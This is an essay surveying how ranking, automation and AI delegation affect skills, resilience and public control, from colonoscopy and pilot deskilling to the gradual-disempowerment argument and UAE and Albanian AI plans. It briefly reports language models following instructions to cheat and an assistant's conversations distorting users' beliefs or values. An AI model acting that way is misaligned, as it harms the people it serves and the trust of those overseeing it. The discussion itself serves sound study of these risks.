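Spam filters are the least controversial programs that choose what people read. If someone gets 50 junk emails a day and needs three seconds to recognise and delete each one, a filter saves her about 15 hours a year. If she also gets 50 real emails a day and the filter hides one in a thousand, it hides about 18 a year, but she can look for them in the spam folder. A feed has no such folder for the 1,600 posts it didn't show her.

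Ranking can protect readers as well as hold their attention. When Meta's researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both Facebook and Instagram. Critics who want to abolish ranking have to accept this increase or explain how else to prevent it. A chronological feed is also biased towards whoever posts most often.

Software can also reach people whom human editors rarely serve. A refugee can ask in her own language about a rule published only in German, and a blind reader can get a description of a photograph. Editors could translate or describe a few pages, but not millions. AI answers are imperfect, but without them these readers would often get no answer.

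### Whether readers can choose something else

Defenders of ranking often reply that nobody has to use it. A reader can change her settings, unfollow people or go to another website. The EU's Digital Services Act supports such choices by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

Some people do choose how their feed is ordered. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. The other 76% had the ranked feed, which was the default, so we can't tell how many of them preferred it and how many had never looked at the setting. A platform can also change what a setting does after people have chosen it. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 press report that X now ranks posts in its "Following"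 feed too. Anyone who had picked that feed to avoid the algorithm would have had to notice the change.

People often don't notice when their feeds change. At the end of Piccardi's experiment, 74.2% of participants said the browser extension hadn't affected their experience of X. That figure includes people whose feeds stayed the same, but it suggests that many of the others missed the change. Readers can hardly object to a selection when they don't know what it left out, and the secrecy of the models makes that harder to find out.

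More detailed controls would help. The same paper cites a report that in December 2025 Instagram began letting people adjust the topics behind their recommended videos. Someone tired of angry posts could perhaps ask for fewer of them, which she can't do by choosing between "ranked" and "chronological". But she can only change her own feed. Her neighbours will still vote after reading theirs, and the politicians she follows will still write for the ranking most people use.

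## Whether reliance on computers erodes skills and fallbacks

A person or institution depends on a computer system when it can no longer do the task tolerably without it. A reader doesn't depend on a ranked feed, because they can still find the news without it, but a benefits office that switches off its software may be unable to pay anyone. For the office, doing the task tolerably means working by hand fast enough that claimants can pay their rent, even if the software is faster.

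Critics of automation argue that people who use it tend to become dependent on it. People who stop doing a task get worse at it, and their employer then finds it harder to check the computer's work, replace the computer or carry on when it fails. Defenders answer that people have always given up old skills when they got better tools.

An office can come to depend on a program in several ways. A caseworker who assessed claims for ten years may forget how, while a younger colleague who has only checked the program's results may never have learned. An office can also have skilled caseworkers but too few of them, with no paper forms and no copy of the current rules outside the program. Or it may be unable to switch programs because only the current supplier's software can read its records. Retraining would help the caseworker who forgot, but it wouldn't replace the forms or make the records readable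 in other software.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Late in 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was installed and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The true drop could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

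The study measured what doctors found rather than how they felt about their skills, but their working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, which could have left doctors rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

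Another figure from the study supports these doubts. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%. If they had only become worse at working unaided, the software should have made up the difference. The shortfall could be chance, or the doctors may have searched less carefully in every examination, but a change in patients or workload would also explain it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how busy the doctors were.

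In a letter about the study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. That would be harmless while the software works, but van de Sande and colleagues accept that it becomes unsafe if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

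*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, so a newer Norwegian trial is important. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

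The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so a habit of waiting for its marks could have worn off. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mostly small growths, since they found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. Even so, their results are too uncertain to rule out a drop of about five points.

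### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different automatic systems switched off. The pilots could still steer and scan their instruments fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant navigation error.

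The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When an altimeter failed, every pilot noticed something odd, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When blocked sensors gave false airspeeds, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. A similar fault had occurred in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

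Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. But pilots whose thoughts more often wandered from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Following along with the computer may help pilots keep the skill, but it could also be that better pilots pay more attention.

Manual flying skills can suffer too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, counts 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner. Reports on 41 of them mentioned weak manual flying, slow recognition of the problem or wrong control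 movements. But well-practiced pilots can also make such mistakes, so the count doesn't show how many cases automation caused.

People's opinions of their own skills are a poor guide to their actual ability. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. Surveys about deskilling also rely on such opinions. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked lung specialists how they see the risk, so it can't show whether any of them have become worse at their work.

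### Learning with an AI assistant

Trainees who always have a computer's help may never acquire the skill, and the evidence for this is stronger because researchers can assign the help at random. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they did 48% better than other students on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group had a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and they did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

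*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half could use GPT-5 for the first 12, and could get a solution by typing "answer?". On the last three, without AI, this group did worse than the others and gave up more readily. The test came immediately after the help ended, so the effect might have faded within a day. The others had also just practised on 12 problems by themselves.

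Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like these don't establish that people lose skill for good, and warns against treating reports of reduced effort as evidence of lost skill. People who say they think less hard when they use AI might do just as well as before if tested.

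Some studies are hard to interpret because participants chose whether to use AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. The researchers randomised only the cost of the help, so people who were already struggling may have asked for it more.

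How people use a computer seems to affect their skills more than whether they use one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large gain. The participants did the difficult part themselves, unlike someone who just asks the computer for the answer.

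Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that a programmer who uses AI to avoid practice can produce the same work as one who uses it to practise better. An employer therefore can't easily tell which kind of user a job applicant has been. Yao linked the records of 10,419 users of a programming practice site to two competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns are consistent with the idea that the competitions' qualifying rounds keep out people who let AI replace their practice. An office could likewise test its staff without the software to find out whether they could manage alone.

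### A three-day outage

Staff who can still do the work by hand can't make up for a failed system if there are too few of them. Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases a day. Its system can process 12,000 a day, and its staff can process 500 by hand. If the system fails for three days, 30,000 cases arrive and staff process 1,500, so 28,500 are waiting when the system restarts. It can then process only 2,000 more cases a day than arrive, so the backlog takes over 14 days to clear.

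| Situation | Cases waiting when the system returns | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 28,500 | 14.3 |
| Staff keep processing 500 a day after it returns | 28,500 | 11.4 |
| Twice as many staff, during the outage only | 27,000 | 13.5 |
| System can process 15,000 a day | 28,500 | 5.7 |
| Outage lasts ten days | 95,000 | 47.5 |

Doubling the staff barely helps, because they would still handle only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each day. Spare computing capacity helps much more, though the office has to pay for it all year. The staff could still make a big difference to people who can't wait. If 3% of cases are emergencies, the staff could handle all 300 a day by hand. But they would need to identify those cases without the system, which may hold the only record of how urgent each case is.

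### CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024, organisations around the world had to fall back on their staff at the same time, because the security company CrowdStrike had sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

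Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Some hospitals postponed operations, and airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It took much longer to recover than its rivals, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't keep up with all the changes. Like the office with 28,500 cases, Delta had too little spare capacity to catch up quickly.

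On 20 October 2025 Amazon, which rents computing power to other companies, had a major failure at its data centres in northern Virginia. Two programs that maintained the internet address of an important database interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could no longer find the database. The automatic repair didn't work, and engineers had to fix the address themselves. That took less than three hours, but related faults lasted most of the day and disrupted banks, messaging apps and the British tax office's website.

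Few of the people affected had chosen to depend on CrowdStrike or Amazon. A hospital might have chosen its patient-record system carefully and never considered which security program ran on the same computers.

### The cost of leaving a supplier

Even a reliable system can leave its owner dependent on its supplier. Suppose a rival would charge an office 700,000 a year, but switching would cost 2 million for converting records, retraining staff and running both systems for a while. Spread over five years, that cost adds 400,000 a year to the rival's price, so the current supplier can charge up to 1.1 million a year before the office would save money by leaving.

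The British Post Office came to depend on a faulty accounting system. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from branches when it wasn't, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused errors in branch accounts. Thousands of branches couldn't trade without the system, so the Post Office was still running it in 2025, after abandoning a move to IBM and struggling to build its own replacement.

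### Writing, calculators and maps

Defenders of automation reply that people have had these fears about every useful tool. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop using their memories. Parents and teachers worried about calculators, and people now worry that drivers who rely on GPS can't find their way without it.

Some of these fears turned out to be exaggerated. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of calculators in 1986 and found that pupils who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at arithmetic on paper, except in fourth grade, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Satellite navigation may do more harm. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) retested 13 drivers after three years, and those who had used it more in the meantime had lost more spatial memory. But the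 sample was very small, and drivers whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have used satellite navigation more.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king warns that writing will weaken memory. He was probably right, since few people today can recite a long epic, but almost nobody minds because books preserve the words better. This history shows that losing a skill can be worth it, but it isn't evidence that new tools leave skills intact.

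Losing a skill does little harm when the tool is reliable, people can see when it fails, and someone can still check its results. A calculator meets these conditions. It almost never makes a mistake, a flat battery leaves the screen blank, and another calculator can check the answer. Satellite navigation meets them on an ordinary drive but not on a warship, because an enemy can jam or fake the signal. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015.

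When software wrongly refuses a benefit claim, the letter often looks the same as a correct refusal, so the error is hard to notice. If the office has also lost the staff who knew how to assess a claim, nobody there can check the result. Calculators and autopilots are very different cases, though Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI with both. The pilots in Casner's study needed their old skills because a faulty instrument kept showing a plausible number.

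### What the remedies cost

The obvious way to preserve a skill is to practise without the computer. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and track doctors' results with and without it separately. Some patients may get worse care during these periods. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software and 31.9% without it. If they switched it off for one examination in ten, they would find polyps in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Experienced doctors found no more with the software than without it, so their patients would lose little or nothing if it were switched off.

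It isn't clear that this remedy works. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without the software after it arrived, which is far more practice than anyone proposes. If the drop in detection was a real loss of skill, that practice didn't prevent it.

Aviation has more experience with manual drills. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to allow and even encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot whenever it was safe. But Leonidov notes that the rules don't require regular manual flying between yearly checks. Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest moving long-haul pilots to short routes more often, since short flights give them more practice at take-offs and landings. This is awkward to schedule but needs no extra simulator time.

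What people practise also matters. Pilots in Casner's study who had trained for puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a research review, says that system developers have struggled for decades to maintain people's skills cheaply, especially for tasks that people may never have to perform for real.

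An office could keep its staff in practice by having them process 500 cases by hand one day each quarter while the system handles the rest. If a caseworker's time costs 60 per case, each drill would cost 30,000. The staff could also compare their decisions with the system's to find errors. Keeping enough staff to process all 10,000 cases by hand would cost 600,000 a day, the expense the office bought the system to avoid.

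A second supplier can help with both outages and lock-in, but the office has to pay for two contracts and decide what to do when the two systems disagree about a case. Suppose each system is down 1% of the time, or almost four days a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for less than an hour a year. But if half of each system's downtime comes from failures at a cloud or security company that both suppliers use, both are down at once for almost two days a year. Before signing a second contract, the office should therefore ask each supplier which other companies its system depends on.

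## Who is in control when many decisions are delegated

An office that depends on one program can still plan to stop using it, though this may be expensive. Stopping is harder when every office around it has also delegated its decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses one program to decide claims, the tax office uses another to choose whom to audit, and the ministry above them uses a language model to draft the rules that both programs apply. Each choice may be sensible, but a citizen who thinks the rules are unfair now deals with a program at every stage, and a minister who wants to change the rules has to rely on other programs to predict the effects.

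Several writers have argued that such delegations can together leave the public with less control, even if every one of them is an improvement. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each delegation saves somebody time or money.
2. Competition punishes organisations that refuse to delegate.
3. Institutions respond to ordinary people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
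4. As institutions come to need people less, they will therefore respond to them less.

The argument doesn't assume that the computers make mistakes or seek power. It developed over more than sixty years from a simpler worry about speed.

### Wiener's bottle factory

Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected the common view that people can always control a machine because they built it. A program that learned checkers could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but thought they might do so only long after the machine had finished.

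Control requires information as well as a way to stop the machine. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, an owner who notices after a week has 28,000 unsold bottles. After six months he has about 720,000, although he could have switched the factory off at any time.

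Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The Flash Crash fits his account well, because the trading programs reacted to one another within seconds. Robodebt fits it less well, because officials had warnings for years and carried on. Unlike the factory owner, who wants to stop as soon as he knows the facts, a minister who is counting on the savings may not want to stop.

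### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Weizenbaum objected that computers lack the wisdom to judge people. The philosopher John Danaher worries about the effect on the public even when computers decide well. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy.

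Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy. He adapts this argument from David Estlund, who opposes rule by experts on the grounds that a government owes people reasons they can understand, even if the experts know best.

Amazon's warehouses show how people can lose their understanding of a system that works. The company's software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. This saves space and time, and the workers know why Amazon does it, but none of them could find anything without the software. Danaher fears that people could lose their understanding of public decisions in the same way. He thinks citizens should be able to examine the factors a program uses to find likely tax evaders, not just be told that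 it finds them. Examining those factors gets harder as agencies build new programs on top of old ones.

He doesn't recommend dismantling these systems. They can help an understaffed tax office collect money for public services, and may treat minorities more fairly than officials do. It seems difficult to him to keep the benefits without losing public understanding, and he ends pessimistically.

A published reply, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations. By this standard, an incomprehensible program might be acceptable for timing traffic lights, but not for setting tax bills if it left people unable to contest a mistake. This seems right for single programs, but it answers less of Danaher's worry about many programs together, because people may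 become unable to tell whether anyone has violated their rights.

### Gradual disempowerment

Wiener and Danaher explain how people might fail to understand what computers do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason why institutions might stop caring whether people understand. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because neither can run without people. Workers' pay has been about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the paper argues that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider political rights.

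Their main evidence is the "rentier state", a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 it spends from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers emigrate, it loses 8. If it gets only 10 from wages and most of its money from taxing AI companies, the same emigration costs it 1, so it has much less reason to find out why they left.

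People who lose their wages could live on shares in AI companies or payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that state payments would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay prosperous but have little say. In the worst outcome, people can't get even basic necessities, and humanity could die out. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

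### How much people will hand over

All this assumes that people will keep finding it worthwhile to delegate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this will happen quickly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) likens AI to earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between a model that does well in tests and a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

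A slow spread would give governments more time, but it is a weak objection to an argument about gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, on the blog oliviahelens, adds that effects can arrive gradually without being continuous with those of past technologies. The prediction about jobs is a better objection because institutions would still need people, but it matters what those people do. Cigna's doctors were also supposed to control a program, and they signed its refusals without reading them.

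*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how often individuals let AI decide for them. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values. In one type of exchange, the assistant wrote a whole message to a user's partner and the user apparently sent it unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

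The researchers judged the risk from the text of the conversations, so they couldn't tell how most of these people's lives went afterwards. The study also covers private choices, not decisions by governments. It does support the premise that people find delegating appealing, even when it may be bad for them.

### Whether law and elections can reverse it

Competition forces an organisation to delegate only if its rivals are free to. Suppose insurers earn 3 on each policy after spending 5 on human review of claims. If one insurer drops the review and cuts its price by 4, the others will lose money matching that price unless they drop the review too. If the law requires every insurer to keep the review, customers pay 5 more for a policy, but no insurer gains by dropping it. Most benefits offices have no competitors, so the pressure on them to delegate comes from budgets and ministers, whom voters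 can replace.

Governments have reversed delegations before, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model and Australia with income averaging. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that the ordinary legal order can control AI too.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that laws could require human oversight, tax AI profits or forbid AI systems to own property, but they expect such laws to delay the loss of human control at best. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it or lobbying against it, and a country that holds back may lose ground to others. In a reply to critics, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that specialists tend to rely on some other system to solve the problem. For example, economists say the state can regulate the economy, but don't ask what will keep the state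 responsive to people once it also needs fewer of them.

Reversal also requires people who can do the work. Amsterdam could go back to its caseworkers because it still had them. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) applies the worry about lost skills to whole institutions. If many agencies lost their expertise at once, voters could elect a government that promised to restore human decisions but had nobody with the skills to make them.

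Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on different grounds. He argues that accounts like Kulveit's include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would react to what they expected AI to do, and the resulting conflict could change the course of events well before the technology matured. The cases in earlier sections support him. Robodebt's victims went to court, and a charity won changes to Australia's aged-care system within months.

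However, those people were reacting to visible harm. People who get good service from a government they can no longer influence have less to protest about. Kulveit and colleagues also forecast that governments will use AI to predict and stop protests. To do this, security services would have to become much more capable than they need to be to catch ordinary criminals.

### Systems that already escape control

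Another objection is that ordinary people never had the control they are supposed to be losing. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also simplify a complicated world so that millions of strangers can coordinate. A price reduces a farmer's year to one number, and a benefits form reduces a claimant's life to a set of answers. Farrell and Shalizi say these older systems are often indifferent to individuals and sometimes hostile to them. A factory worker who lost his job in a recession in 1930 also had no control over the market conditions that put him out of work.

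The comparison weakens any claim that AI is ending a period of strong public control. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on institutions now being aligned with people well enough for mistakes to get corrected. But the market of 1930 still needed workers and customers, and governments that ignored the unemployed risked losing elections or worse. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore agree that people have always had limited control and still argue that people could lose the control they have.

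A more serious problem with the premise that institutions respond to those they need is that they may also respond to people who have established rights. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil revenues and has remained a democracy through decades of large ones, which suggests that established rights can survive a fall in the state's need for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still staff Norway's courts, police and ministries. Whether rights would last without these staff depends on how much the staff do to protect them.

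### Officials who refuse an order

A ruler who wants to do something unlawful usually needs other people's help. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, head of the US tax service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. If a program had chosen whom to audit, the White House would have needed only someone willing to add the names.

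Suppose an unlawful order requires 100 officials, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87%. If software means only three officials are needed, the chance falls to 6%. Real officials don't act independently, since one person's courage or fear affects the others, but the number who have to know about an order still matters a great deal.

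Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments may find AI attractive because a system they successfully control doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. A government can't easily get a system that refuses bribes but would also refuse an order it thought was wrong.

Experiments suggest that machines are more obedient than people. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct either a person or a language model to do tasks in which cheating paid. The models were far more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicitly forbidding cheating on the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. However, the stakes were small sums of money, and an official who fears for her job may be more obedient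 than a volunteer in an experiment.

Officials are also an unreliable check, as Robodebt showed, and some of their refusals are abuses. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that same-sex couples could marry, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences that a program would have issued.

Engineers could also build some of this check into software. A tax program could reject any audit without a recorded legal ground and permanently log who tried to add it. This would work better than relying on a brave official, as long as the people giving the orders couldn't change the program. If one ministry controls it, a single update can remove the safeguard from every office. Requiring a court or an independent auditor to approve such changes would restore part of the check that Walters and Shultz provided.

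### Half of the Emirati government

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced the most ambitious plan of this kind. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government aims to move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, called AI an "executive partner". Ministries are to introduce the agents in phases and assess their performance, and the government promises to train all federal employees. Aletihad (2026) reported that the minister in charge presented the plan to more than 400 senior officials in May.

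The announcement promises autonomous decisions but also AI that will "support decisions", so it is unclear how much the agents will decide. It is also unclear what share of requests the 50% target would cover. Suppose a government offers 100 services, and ten of them account for 90% of all requests. It could meet the target by automating 50 of the less common services, which would leave agents handling fewer than 10% of requests, or by including the ten popular ones among the 50, which would raise that share to more than 90%.

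Supporters expect large gains in speed. *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes agents that process applications, trigger actions and coordinate tasks across departments with limited human involvement. A business owner who now waits for three offices to approve a permit would have good reason to welcome that.

Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They warn that agents make decisions in sequence, so nobody may be able to trace a harmful result to its cause. They also argue that accountability disappears through a series of purchases that each remove some human oversight, not through an open seizure of power. In one of their examples, programs in Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people received,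 and cut some people's care by 20% to 50%. Another example is the Dutch childcare scandal, for which they blame the model more than the official inquiries did.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's best point is about incentives. The government says it will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new system and how well they master AI. A minister who delays because an AI agent wrongly refuses residence permits may look worse than one who doesn't check. The government has created this competitive pressure itself, since no rival company is forcing ministries to delegate. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also expect other governments to feel pressure to follow.

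The United Arab Emirates can't clearly show whether automation makes a government less responsive, because it is a federation of monarchies with large oil revenues, and most of its residents are foreigners who can't vote. Elections were never likely to reverse the plan. But where elections are weak, more depends on officials who can hear an explanation, make an exception or refuse an order. Outsiders could see how much of that discretion remains if the government published how many decisions agents make, how often people overturn them and who can change the agents' instructions.

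### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's announcement was more dramatic but apparently changed less. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a member of his cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public contracts and make them completely free of corruption. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents.

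The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so legally a person remained in charge. The government doesn't seem to have published a record of any contract Diella awarded, or explained how Diella would choose a winner. Answering questions on a website is a real use of AI, but it is very different from deciding which company gets a contract to build a road.

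If Diella did start awarding contracts, bidders couldn't bribe it, but they could still bribe the people who wrote its criteria. In December 2025 a court put the director of the state agency that developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concerned the agency's own contracts, not any decision by Diella. Even so, a bidder who wanted to cheat an automated system would need to corrupt only the few people who control it, whereas before he might have needed an official in every ministry.
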